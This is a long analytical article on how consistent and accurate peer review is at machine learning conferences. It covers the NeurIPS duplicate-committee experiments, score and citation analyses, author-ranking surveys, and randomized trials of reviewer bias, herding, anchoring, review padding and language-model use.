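Beygelzimer and colleagues used the area chairs' own labels to check how many splits were close calls. They stopped counting a split as inconsistent if the accepting area chair had been willing to see the poster rejected, or if the rejecting area chair had been willing to accept the paper and the other had recommended an ordinary poster. The disagreement rate dropped from 23.0% to 16.0%, or from 203 papers to about 141. By this count, roughly three splits in ten were close calls. The labels are imperfect, because area chairs sometimes changed a decision late in the process and forgot to update them. For example, nine papers apparently ended up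 as rejections that the area chair was willing to downgrade further.

After the decisions, the organizers showed the area chairs and senior area chairs of the split papers what the other committee had written and asked for their opinion. In 48% of the responses, the chair said that the paper was borderline and that there had been no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought that the other committee had been right. It is fair to say that about half of the splits were borderline, but "most" would go slightly beyond the evidence. The organizers received feedback on only 99 of the 203 split papers, and heard from both committees on only 18. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that the chairs who replied may also have been the more conscientious ones.

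For 24 of the duplicated papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions. A borderline paper would normally produce some dissent within a committee, so these cases are hard to explain as close calls. Some of that unanimity may have developed during the discussion, when reviewers read each other's opinions and can change their scores. But discussion and rebuttals brought the two committees almost no closer together. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 after the first reviews and 0.586 at the end.

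Authors may also have caused some of the disagreement. The organizers had asked them to answer both sets of reviews, but some put far more effort into the copy with the better scores, and a few told the organizers they would. In 50 cases, the authors commented only on the higher-scoring copy. The acceptance rate was 22.7% for duplicated papers and 25.8% for papers outside the experiment, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that the uneven rebuttals may explain the gap. Ignoring one copy completely probably didn't cause many split decisions, though. NeurIPS accepted only two of those 50 papers, so both committees must have rejected almost all the others. Halfhearted answers to reviews of the lower-scoring copy could have mattered more, but nobody has measured how common they were.

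### Errors that one committee caught and the other missed

Neither experiment was designed to measure whether the committees were right, though the fatal-flaw rule came closest. Of the 203 papers that only one committee accepted in 2021, NeurIPS rejected four because of a flaw that the program chairs considered fatal. One of the four had been a spotlight for the committee that accepted it. The committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal in two other papers, which NeurIPS accepted on conditions that the committees worked out together.

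The chairs' survey responses are consistent with this. Beygelzimer and colleagues sort most of the cases into three groups. In the first, the paper was borderline. In the second, the committees disagreed about the value of the work or the severity of its limitations. In the third, one committee found a significant problem that the other did not, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. Beygelzimer and colleagues don't report how many papers were in the third group. That group also mixes different kinds of problem, because a paper that repeats earlier work can still be correct.

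Dividing four by 203, or by the 401 acceptances, doesn't give the rate at which reviewers let serious errors through. The organizers looked for a fatal flaw only where one committee had accepted the paper and the other had objected to it. Nobody looked further at the 99 papers that both committees accepted, so any errors they both missed there went uncounted. If both rejected a paper, nobody needed to establish whether it was wrong or merely dull. Errors that were fixable, or that affected a minor result, didn't count as fatal. The program chairs may also have misjudged some cases, because they were settling a dispute between reviewers, not checking the papers from scratch.

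The four cases suggest a rough minimum for the number of accepted papers with serious errors. In an ordinary year, each of those papers would have gone to one committee, with an even chance of getting the one that accepted it, so about two of the 882 papers would have been accepted despite their flaws. At the same rate, that is around 20 of the 8,765 papers still under review in 2021 when the first reviews came out. Because the estimate rests on only four cases, the real number could easily be less than half or more than double that. But the estimate covers only flaws that a second committee happened to notice and that the chairs then judged fatal, so the total should be higher.

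A better estimate would need a record of every serious error each committee found, which neither pair of program chairs published. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If few do, most of the fish are still uncaught. Similarly, two committees that each found many errors but few of the same ones would probably have missed many more. Langford speculated in 2015 that review might reliably reject the bottom 20% of papers, "which are actively wrong", but he added that this was unconfirmed. The 2021 experiment didn't settle it.

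### What the two sets of reviews had in common

The reviews of the accepted duplicates are public, so researchers can compare the committees' criticisms as well as their decisions. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to divide 2,319 reviews of 298 papers into individual comments and match those that made the same point. Only 34% of comments had a match in the other committee's reviews when differences in detail were allowed, and 12% had an exact match. Although each paper typically had seven or eight reviewers in all, 81% of the distinct issues were raised by just one reviewer.

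The overlap was lower for comments a reader could check against the paper (31%), such as a complaint about a missing comparison, than for general assessments (40%), such as calling the work incremental. Two committees were thus more likely to share an opinion of a paper than to notice the same specific defect, which helps explain how one committee could find a broken proof and the other accept the paper. However, Liu and colleagues count trivial and important comments alike, and reviewers may converge on the important ones, so the low overlap doesn't mean that a committee overlooks most serious errors.

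Reviewers' criticisms were also often mistaken. For 101 of the papers, Liu and colleagues had a language model compare the comments with the paper's text, and required it to quote a passage before marking a comment as refuted. It marked 18% of the checkable comments as refuted. Comments that both committees had made were no more accurate than the rest. The true error rate may be lower, because the model checked comments against the final version of each paper, not the one that reviewers saw. Nearly nine out of ten refuted comments assumed that something was missing, and authors may have added it in response. The model also could not confirm that a step in a proof was invalid, though it could confirm that a paper lacked something.

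Liu and colleagues then found that area chairs repeated in their decision notes 6% of the issues that one reviewer had raised, 27% of those raised by two, and 57% of those raised by three or more. Whether the paper refuted the criticism made no difference, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the area chair "filters by consensus, not by truth". That is a little harsh, since an area chair who receives 18 issues and writes about four has to leave most of them out, and might well keep a fatal one that only one reviewer had spotted. Their sample can't show whether area chairs do this. It consists of 298 accepted papers, which is exactly the 302 that at least one committee accepted minus the four that NeurIPS rejected for fatal flaws. The sample therefore appears to exclude the clearest cases of an error that one committee missed.

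The 2021 committees also disagreed about which papers needed ethics review. One flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, with only 3 in common. By chance, they would be expected to share less than one, so the flags weren't arbitrary. Still, a paper that one committee flagged had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other. Whether anyone examined a paper for possible harm therefore depended heavily on who reviewed it.

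### No repeat since 2021

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR do not appear to have run another duplicate-review experiment. Huang, an independent researcher writing in October 2026, describes the NeurIPS trials of 2014 and 2021 as the only direct measurements of how often a new set of reviewers would change a decision. NeurIPS still runs randomized experiments on its review process, but their subject changes from year to year. For ICLR, Huang estimates from published scores that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. This estimate is close to the NeurIPS results, but it comes from a statistical model of how committees behave. ICML has no comparable figure.

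The available numbers are at least five years old, and submissions have grown a great deal since then. The extra work is one obstacle to a new trial. The 2021 experiment added about 10% to the committee's workload, and the organizers had to recruit extra reviewers and chairs. But the precision of the result depends on the number of duplicated papers, not their share of submissions. At a conference the size of ICML 2026, with over 24,000 papers, duplicating 900 would give about the same precision as in 2021 with less than 4% more work.

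## What the scores measure: statistical models, citations and authors' own rankings

Studying ordinary reviews takes less work than running another duplicate trial, because every paper already gets three or four scores. Reviewers of the same paper often disagree, and researchers have used these disagreements to estimate how much of a score reflects the paper and how much reflects the particular reviewer. They have also compared the scores with later citations and with authors' opinions of their own work.

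### Three parts of a score

NeurIPS chairs have adjusted scores for strict and lenient reviewers since at least 2005. For the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence did this with a statistical model that treats each score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality of the paper + reviewer's offset + individual opinion

Quality is the part of the scores that all of a paper's reviewers share. The offset is how generous a reviewer is across all the papers they handle. Individual opinion is the remainder, how much more or less this reviewer likes this paper than others do. The conference had about 6,000 scores, too few to estimate every quality, offset and opinion separately, so Cortes and Lawrence assumed that each part follows a bell curve and estimated its variance, a measure of how widely it spreads.

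The variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for individual opinion, so differences in generosity made up 9% of the total. Once the model removes them, quality and individual opinion contribute almost equally, and the scores of two reviewers of the same paper should have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that about half of a typical score is opinion that other reviewers don't share. They call the shared half "objective quality", but the model cannot separate agreement due to a paper's merit from agreement due to shared prejudice.

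They also compare the predicted 0.50 with the correlation of 0.55 they measured between the two committees in the duplicate trial, and consider the figures consistent. But the prediction is for two single reviews, while the measurement is for the average scores of two committees with about three reviewers each. Averaging three reviews cuts the variance from individual opinion to a third, so the model predicts a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75, between committee averages. The measured 0.55 is about three standard errors below that. Working backwards from 0.55, two single reviews from different committees would correlate at only 0.29, meaning that less than a third of the variance in a single reviewer's scores would be shared between committees.

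Discussion within each committee could explain part of the difference, since it can bring reviewers' scores closer together. The model counts the resulting agreement as quality, but discussion in one committee does not affect the other committee's scores. Huang raises this problem for ICLR scores, and it applies equally to the 2014 model.

Cortes and Lawrence then used the model to simulate the whole experiment. With three reviewers per paper and an acceptance rate of 23%, they found that a second committee should accept 61% to 63% of the first committee's papers. The real figure was about 50%. As they point out, the experiment was small enough for chance to explain the gap, but the lower correlation is enough to explain it. If committee averages follow a bell curve and each committee accepts its top 23%, a correlation of 0.75 gives an accept precision of 62%, and a correlation of 0.55 gives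 49%.

More reviewers would make decisions more repeatable, but with diminishing returns. At the measured correlation of 0.55, doubling the number of reviewers per paper from three to six would raise accept precision from 49% to about 59%. Raising it another ten points would take twelve reviewers per paper. Conferences that already give each reviewer five or six papers could hardly assign that many.

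### Nine years of ICLR scores

Huang applied a similar approach to the public record of ICLR in a preprint that covers 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025.

Huang first built a model that separates a paper's quality from reviewer noise. ICLR has changed its rating scale several times, and in 2020 reviewers could choose from only four scores, so the model treats each score as a rough reading of an underlying opinion and lets the boundaries between scores differ from year to year. Quality accounts for between 38% and 58% of the variance, depending on the year. Huang had no reviewer identities and so had to count reviewers' generosity as noise. On the same basis, the figure in the 2014 model is 46%. Next, Huang fitted a formula that predicts whether ICLR accepts a paper from the average and spread of its scores. Finally, Huang simulated two committees for every paper that had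 received a decision and counted how often they disagreed.

Huang got the figure of 20% to 25% disagreement by simulating the usual number of reviewers for each year. For 2025, Huang estimates that a second committee would reject about a third of the papers the first accepted, compared with half at NeurIPS in 2021. ICLR isn't necessarily more consistent, because it accepts around 40% of the papers that reach a decision, and flip rates tend to fall as acceptance rates rise.

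Huang tested the method by adjusting it to the acceptance rate of the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and comparing the results. The real committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that authors did not withdraw. The simulation gives 24.0% with three reviewers per committee, which is compatible with the real figure, but 21.9% with four, which is too low to be compatible. Public NeurIPS reviews suggest that four was the usual number, so the method probably makes committees look too consistent. Huang closed most of the gap by adding some randomness to the final decision, which raises the estimate to 25.7%.

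The test is also much better at ruling out low noise than high noise. When Huang set the share of quality to 70%, the simulated disagreement fell to 11.5%, which is clearly too low. But a share of 20%, which would mean much noisier reviewers than the ICLR scores suggest, still fitted the NeurIPS data. The estimate of 20% to 25% may therefore be somewhat low, although Huang does not claim to know the net direction of the error.

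ICLR's submissions grew about 24-fold over these nine years, which might have made its decisions less consistent. If every committee had two reviewers, Huang's estimates of disagreement would rise by 0.62 percentage points a year. About two-thirds of that rise comes from withdrawals, which went from none in the 2017 data to a quarter of all papers in 2025. Withdrawn papers mostly have low scores, and the remaining papers are harder to agree on. ICLR also moved from three reviewers per paper to four in 2021, which made decisions more consistent. With the actual numbers of reviewers, disagreement rises by 0.25 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. With only nine yearly figures, however, a modest increase could easily have gone undetected.

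The study's results call for some caution because Huang registered the analysis plan on 5 October 2026, after model fitting had begun, and chose the main comparison with NeurIPS, including the use of four reviewers, after seeing results. Huang discloses all this in the preprint and intends to register predictions for ICLR 2026 before analyzing that year's data.

### Citations seven years later

Cortes and Lawrence tested the 2014 scores against citation counts taken seven years after the conference. Because a few papers attract thousands of citations and many attract almost none, they used the logarithm of the count to keep the most cited papers from dominating the result.

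They found all 414 accepted papers and searched for the 1,264 rejected ones by title and author. They traced 680 of the rejected papers, 427 of which had appeared at another conference or in a journal. Reviewers had given each paper a quality score, a confidence score and a yes-or-no judgment on whether it might have a major impact.

| Reviewers' score | Papers | Correlation with citations | Standard error |
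|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Potential impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Confidence | 414 accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 | 0.04 |

Among accepted papers, the score that mattered most for acceptance had no detectable relation to later citations. Reviewers predicted citations slightly better when asked directly about impact, even though the two committees agreed much less about impact than about quality (correlations of 0.27 and 0.55).

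Confidence was the best predictor, which is odd because that question is about the reviewer, not the paper. Cortes and Lawrence again suspect clear writing, which could make reviewers more confident and also attract citations. There is little sign that confident reviewers review more carefully, which would be another explanation. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) used a language model to rate reviews from NeurIPS 2022 and ICLR 2023 on how correct, complete and well supported they were. These ratings had almost no relation to the reviewers' confidence.

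Cortes and Lawrence conclude from the two correlations for quality that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. The data support this conclusion only weakly, although it fits the finding that rejections are more repeatable than acceptances. Even among rejected papers, a correlation of 0.22 means that quality scores account for only about 5% of the variation in citations. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

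### Does review recognize weak papers better than strong ones?

Accepted papers nearly all have high scores, and correlations look weaker when one of the quantities varies little. If scores follow a bell curve and a conference accepts the top quarter, the scores of accepted papers spread about two-thirds as widely as those of rejected papers. By this rough calculation, scores that were equally informative about both groups would have a correlation with citations of around 0.15 among accepted papers, compared with 0.22 among rejected papers. The actual figure for accepted papers was 0.05. The gap of 0.10 is slightly less than two standard errors, so it is suggestive at best. But NeurIPS does not accept papers strictly by score, so the scores of accepted papers probably varied more than this calculation assumes, which would make the gap somewhat larger.

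Later data suggest that scores and citations are very weakly related among accepted papers, rather than unrelated. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports correlations of 0.09 to 0.10 for papers accepted at NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023, and 0.12 to 0.19 for those accepted at ICLR from 2018 to 2023. With well over 2,000 NeurIPS papers a year, even correlations this small are unlikely to be due to chance, and they are compatible with the 2014 result. ICLR's correlations may be higher partly because it accepts a larger share of submissions, which leaves a wider range of scores among accepted papers.

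Acceptance also brings citations, because people read and hear about papers at the conference. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020), by Tran and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.46 between the score and citation rankings of all papers submitted to ICLR 2020. The correlations were small within the accepted papers and within the rejected ones. Tran and colleagues attribute most of the overall relation to the exposure that accepted papers receive. That is plausible, but reviewers with good judgment would also produce a citation gap between accepted and rejected papers, so this comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

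Cortes and Lawrence also analyzed accepted and rejected papers separately. This largely deals with the problem for accepted papers, since all of them appeared at the same conference. A similar problem remains for rejected papers, because one that narrowly missed NeurIPS probably had a better chance than others of getting into its next conference, where it would gain exposure. Some of the 0.22 may therefore come from a later committee agreeing with the first one. Leaving out the 584 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could not trace may have had the opposite effect. If many were weak papers that their authors abandoned, including them would make reviewers look better at recognizing weak work.

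The duplicated papers would allow a cleaner test of whether reviewers can recognize influential work. In 2014, NeurIPS published 22 papers that both committees had accepted and 43 that only one had accepted, so all 65 benefited from exposure at the same conference. If reviewers can recognize influential work, the 22 should have more citations on average. Cortes and Lawrence do not report this comparison, and 65 papers would be too few to detect a small difference. The 2021 experiment has larger groups, with 99 papers accepted by both committees and 199 accepted by only one.

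None of this would settle whether the papers are correct. Researchers may cite a false result to refute it, or ignore a correct proof because its subject is obscure. A correlation near zero among accepted papers could occur if reviewers had caught every false claim, leaving only differences in popularity, or if they had caught none. Cortes and Lawrence use citations to measure influence, but acknowledge that citations miss a paper's effects on industry, public policy and public awareness.

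An average score doesn't show how much reviewers disagreed, which can also be a sign of a paper's influence. For ICLR from 2017 to 2019, *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) found that highly cited papers tended to have divided reviewers. In Huang's formula for ICLR decisions, papers with more divided scores are slightly less likely to be accepted than others with the same average. A conference that favors agreement may therefore reject some unusual papers that would have become influential.

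### What authors think of their own papers

Authors know their papers better than any reviewer does, and two surveys compared their judgments with those of the conferences. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked NeurIPS 2021 authors shortly after the submission deadline how likely their papers were to be accepted. The median answer was 70%, even though the survey included the acceptance rate from recent years, about 21%. The actual rate in 2021 was 25.8%.

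Authors' predictions of their papers' chances of acceptance were quite accurate up to 35%. Above that, they had no relation to the outcome, so a paper given a 90% chance was no more likely to be accepted than one given 50%. Rastogi and colleagues scored the predictions by average squared error, where lower is better, and more experienced authors did only slightly better. Those invited as area chairs or senior area chairs scored 0.33, and those invited as reviewers scored 0.36. Answering 25% for every paper would have scored about 0.19.

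Some authors may have exaggerated their optimism because they feared that reviewers might see their answers, even though Rastogi and colleagues promised confidentiality. The survey also received only 27% of the possible answers, and authors who didn't respond may have been less hopeful.

Rankings are more informative than these probabilities, because an author who is too optimistic about everything can still put two papers in the right order. Rastogi and colleagues asked authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. The survey asked co-authors not to discuss their answers, and those who ranked the same two joint papers disagreed almost as often, 32% of the time, so the 34% figure is not strong evidence against the reviewers.

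About half of the authors who answered a later question said that reading the reviews had changed their view of their paper, though the response rate was only 12%. Among those whose papers NeurIPS went on to reject, over 30% thought more highly of their work than before.

ICML ran a similar survey in 2023 to find out whether authors' rankings could improve the scores. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers, knowing that their answers would not affect any decision. ICML accepted 38% of the papers that authors had ranked first among their own and 26% of those they had ranked last. Still, in 42% of cases an author's lowest-ranked paper initially scored at least as well as the highest-ranked one.

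Su and colleagues combined the rankings with the scores using the Isotonic Mechanism, which changes the scores of an author's papers as little as possible to make them fit the author's ranking. Suppose four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, but their author considers the third better than the second. The mechanism replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, giving 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

To test this, Su and colleagues picked one reviewer's score for each paper and used it to predict the average of the other reviewers' scores. Adjusting the chosen scores to fit authors' rankings of their own papers reduced the average squared error by about 21%, from 2.57 to 2.02. Authors therefore know something about how reviewers will score their papers that a single review does not show. But Su and colleagues say that their "ground truth" is the average score that a very large number of reviewers would give, not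 a paper's intrinsic merit, so it would include any misconception that most reviewers share.

Citations offer a check that doesn't depend on other reviewers' scores. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Fan, Zhao and Su, 2025) followed the same papers for more than a year. The papers that authors had ranked highest received twice as many citations as those they had ranked lowest, and the rankings predicted citations better than the review scores did. This is surprising, given how badly authors judged their chances at NeurIPS. As in other citation studies, acceptance may itself have raised citations, since ICML accepted more of the top-ranked papers. Authors may also promote their favorites harder.

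Authors might rank their papers less honestly if the rankings had consequences. A supervisor could favor the paper of a student who is about to look for a job. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025), a published comment on the experiment, warns that authors could try different strategies from one year to the next, and proposes asking reviewers for rankings instead. Su, Zhang and colleagues reply to this and other comments in *Rejoinder* (2026). They say that ICML 2026 is testing the adjusted scores in real decisions, and they expect to report the results later this year.

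### Is there one scale of merit?

Many statistical models of peer review, including the one from 2014, assume that every paper has a true quality that reviewers estimate with some error. Rastogi and colleagues question this assumption. They argue that if a true quality existed, authors would be most likely to know it, at least when comparing their own papers, yet co-authors disagree in about a third of these comparisons.

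The argument has some force, but that amount of disagreement is compatible with a single scale. Suppose there is a right order for any two papers and each co-author independently gets it right 80% of the time. Two co-authors will then disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of cases, exactly the rate in the survey. If they ranked papers at random, they would disagree half the time, so co-authors' judgments clearly have something in common.

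But the same 32% could arise without any errors. If one co-author cares most about rigor and the other about originality, they will disagree whenever one paper is more rigorous and the other more original, even if each judges perfectly by their own standard. Co-authors might also disagree because each favors the papers on which they did most of the work. The survey results can't show which of these explanations is right.

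In the ICML data, Su and colleagues found that co-authors disagreed in 31% of comparisons when the papers' average review scores were within one point of each other, and in 26% when the scores were further apart. This gives only limited support to the idea that co-authors mostly disagree about papers of nearly equal merit, where the order hardly matters. But review scores are noisy, so some papers in the second group may also have been close in merit.

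The 2014 scores are better explained by several scales than by one. Quality, potential impact and confidence had quite different relations to citations, which would be surprising if all three measured the same thing. Authors also distinguish between merit and what reviewers reward. In 7% of comparisons in the NeurIPS survey, they thought the paper they considered better was more likely to be rejected. In their rejoinder, Su and colleagues welcome Yoshua Bengio and Dinghuai Zhang's suggestion that authors rate their papers separately on novelty, rigor and likely long-term impact. They agree that one number may not be enough, since a paper can be flawed but unusually creative, or rigorous but incremental.

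If there are several scales, an average score depends partly on which kinds of merit a paper's reviewers happen to prefer. More reviewers would make the average steadier, but it would then reflect the field's typical preferences. Correctness is separate from these preferences, and neither survey asked authors about it. To measure how well reviewers recognize errors, researchers need papers whose errors they already know.

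## Controlled experiments on what sways reviewers and which errors they catch

Researchers can test what influences reviewers by changing only one thing for a random half of them. If the two halves score the same papers differently by more than chance would explain, the change must be responsible. Most such trials in computer science change something unrelated to a paper's merit, such as whether reviewers see the authors' names, but a few change the paper itself. The most direct test of review as a check on claims is to plant an error in a paper and count how many reviewers report it.

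### Famous names and earlier rejections

The best-known trial of hiding authors' names from reviewers took place at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining that had always shown the names. The organizers divided the reviewers at random into two groups, one that could see the names and one that could not (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017, *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*). Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, though 47 papers ended up with only three reviews. Tomkins and colleagues used the blinded reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality, then estimated how much having certain kinds of author changed the odds of a positive score from a reviewer who saw the names.

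| Paper has an author who is | Papers | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 90 | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 |
| famous (at least three earlier WSDM papers and 100 publications) | 81 | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 |
| at one of the top 50 universities for computer science | 135 | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| female | 219 | 0.78 | 0.55 to 1.11 |

In this model, a paper of average quality with none of these authors had about a 14% chance of a positive score, and having an author from one of the four companies raised that to about 25%. The lower odds for papers with a female author could be due to chance, but the difference was statistically significant when Tomkins and colleagues pooled their result with earlier experiments.

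These figures may exaggerate the bias. Two blinded reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.38, so their average is a rough measure of quality. If papers from famous laboratories were somewhat better in ways that the two blinded reviewers missed, even unbiased reviewers who saw the names would rate those papers higher, and the model would count the difference as favoritism. The experiment also ended before the reviewers' discussion, so it cannot show how many decisions the names changed.

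In a medical trial that Tomkins and colleagues summarize, all reviewers read the same manuscript, so differences in paper quality could not affect the results. Okike and colleagues invented a study and named two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. An orthopaedics journal sent it to 256 reviewers. Among the 119 who completed a review, those who saw the names were significantly more favorable. However, in an economics trial with 1,498 papers, Rebecca Blank found that hiding names made no significant difference to authors at top institutions.

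Double-blind review should remove much of this bias at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, except when a reviewer has already come across the paper online.

Reviewers may also learn that another conference rejected a paper. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of this knowledge on 133 novice reviewers, mostly master's and PhD students who hoped to be invited to review for ICML 2020. Each reviewed one of 19 unpublished papers. In about half the copies, a short checklist on the first page included a line saying that NeurIPS 2019 had rejected the paper. The researchers added this line at random, so it contained no information about the paper.

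Reviewers who saw the label gave an overall score 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% interval 0.24 to 1.30). Of the four criteria, quality fell most, by 0.46 points out of five, while the drop in originality was small enough to be chance. Quality includes soundness, yet the experiments were identical in the copies with and without the label. The scores alone can't show whether the label made reviewers look harder and find more real flaws or just judge the same flaws more severely.

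A reviewer has some reason to mark down a previously rejected paper a little, since rejected papers are weaker on average. But one rejection is weak evidence, given how often the NeurIPS committees disagreed in the duplicate trials. It is unclear whether experienced reviewers would react as the novices did, but novices are a large part of the reviewer pool. A third of NeurIPS reviewers in 2016 were graduate students.

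A paper's conclusion can influence reviewers too. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a 1977 experiment in which Mahoney gave reviewers manuscripts with the same procedure but opposite results. Reviewers were significantly harsher when the results contradicted their own theoretical views. A similar trial with machine learning papers would show whether reviewers in that field are also harsher on results they disagree with.

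### What changes reviewers' minds after the first scores

Reviewers readily adjust to each other's opinions, even invented ones. While medical faculty were reviewing grant proposals, Teplitskiy and colleagues showed them random scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. Almost half of the reviewers (47%) changed their scores, and all but one of those who did moved toward the invented scores.

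Herding in reviewer discussions could give too much influence to whoever speaks first. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, using 1,544 ICML 2020 papers chosen because they looked borderline and had divided reviewers. They asked the most favorable reviewer to open the discussion for 755 papers and the most critical one for the other 789. They then asked the reviewer at the opposite extreme to join in, so that the same people would take part either way, just in a different order.

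If the first speaker swayed the others, papers assigned a favorable opening should have been accepted more often. ICML accepted 21% of them and 25% of the papers assigned a critical opening, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.12). The 95% interval for the effect of a favorable opening on acceptance runs from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher, so any advantage is probably small. Reviewers did not always do as asked, which would weaken any effect. The most favorable reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the favorable group and 9% in the critical group. Still, the reviewers who spoke first had quite different opinions in the two groups, with average initial scores of 4.03 and 2.76 on a six-point scale.

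The scores for each paper moved about a fifth closer together during the discussion, regardless of which reviewer started it. The reviewers who started discussions moved their scores toward those of the rest of the group, and the average score hardly changed. Huang describes this as reviewers adjusting to each other rather than following the most vocal one.

Reviewers who agree after a discussion may still be wrong. In a study of physicians' care cited by Stelmakh and colleagues, Hofer and colleagues (2000) found that discussion increased agreement within pairs of reviewers but not between pairs. The duplicate committees at NeurIPS 2021 showed much the same pattern.

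Authors often complain that their rebuttals have no effect, and at NeurIPS 2016 fewer than 10% of reviews changed in score after the authors replied. Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first estimate when new information arrives, could explain this. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues tested for it in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) with 108 computer scientists, nearly all of them PhD students, who each reviewed the same invented paper in a video call.

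The paper described a tool that flags untrustworthy products in online shops, and its main result was an animated graph. The control group saw a rating rise from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. Liu and colleagues froze the animation for the other group on its first frame, where the rating rose only to 2.23. After these participants submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, showed them the working graph and let them revise their scores.

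| Average score | Frozen graph | After revision | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from the control group's, so Liu and colleagues found no evidence of anchoring. With about 54 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate effect. Revising a score was also easier than in a real rebuttal, because the website was at fault and no reviewer had to admit a misjudgment. The result does suggest that reviewers can change their minds when the new evidence is clear, but many real rebuttals may not contain such evidence.

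The frozen graph showed a tool that achieved almost nothing, and in their first scores, reviewers who saw it rated the paper clearly lower on evaluation, meaning how well the evidence supports the conclusions. Yet their overall score was only half a point lower out of ten, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). At least for this paper, much weaker evidence made little difference to reviewers' overall opinion.

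### Longer reviews look like better reviews

Many experiments on peer review ask area chairs or other researchers to rate the reviews, and treat a higher rating as an improvement. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) tested whether length alone affects these ratings. The researchers took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022 and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding substance, for instance by copying in the paper's abstract or repeating the summary under another heading.

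Each of 458 reviewers and area chairs from the conference saw one review, in either its original or its padded form. The padded reviews scored an average of 4.29 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.73 for the originals. Evaluators also rated the padded reviews 0.31 points higher on a five-point scale for how well the reviews supported their judgments. The 124 area chairs also rated the padded versions higher, though by a smaller margin.

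Authors are even less reliable judges of reviews. Goldberg and colleagues compared pairs of reviews of the same paper that were of similar length and that outsiders had rated about equally. Authors rated the review that recommended acceptance 1.4 points higher than the one that recommended rejection. The comparison was not randomized, but such a large gap is hard to explain except by authors' preference for favorable reviews.

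### Trials with language models

The padding result matters for the recent trials in which language models helped reviewers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality* (2025), Thakkar and colleagues report a randomized trial at ICLR 2025. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, an automated system sent suggestions for making it more informative. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them. The system commented on over 20,000 reviews.

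Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, but some reviewers revise without feedback, so this figure doesn't measure its effect. The randomized comparison is more informative. Dudík and colleagues, who summarize the trial in their own study, report that feedback led to longer reviews, which evaluators found more informative without knowing which reviews had received feedback. Real improvements may well have caused the better ratings, but padded reviews also impressed evaluators who didn't know about the padding. The ratings alone therefore can't prove that the reviews improved, and they don't show whether reviewers caught more errors.

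Dudík and colleagues ran a trial at ICML 2026, which had two rules on reviewers' use of language models. The conservative rule banned it, while the permissive rule let reviewers use the models to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

The organizers assigned the rules at random for only some of the papers and reviewers in the main track. Authors had insisted on the ban for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers, and only about half of the reviewers were happy to work under either rule. All reviewers of position papers worked under the ban.

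The rules made almost no difference to the verdicts. The acceptance rate was 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive rule, and the mean scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviewers were about equally confident under both rules. Reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Dudík and colleagues found that the extra length explained part of this difference in ratings.

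The trial compared two rules, which is not quite the same as comparing reviews written with and without language models. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, compared with 91.5% of those under the permissive rule. ICML caught some of the offenders and, according to its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), desk-rejected 497 papers as a result. Because so many reviewers ignored the ban, the trial probably understates any effect of the models themselves. The averages could also be equal because language models made some reviewers harsher and others more lenient. None of the outcomes measured whether the reviewers' criticisms were correct.

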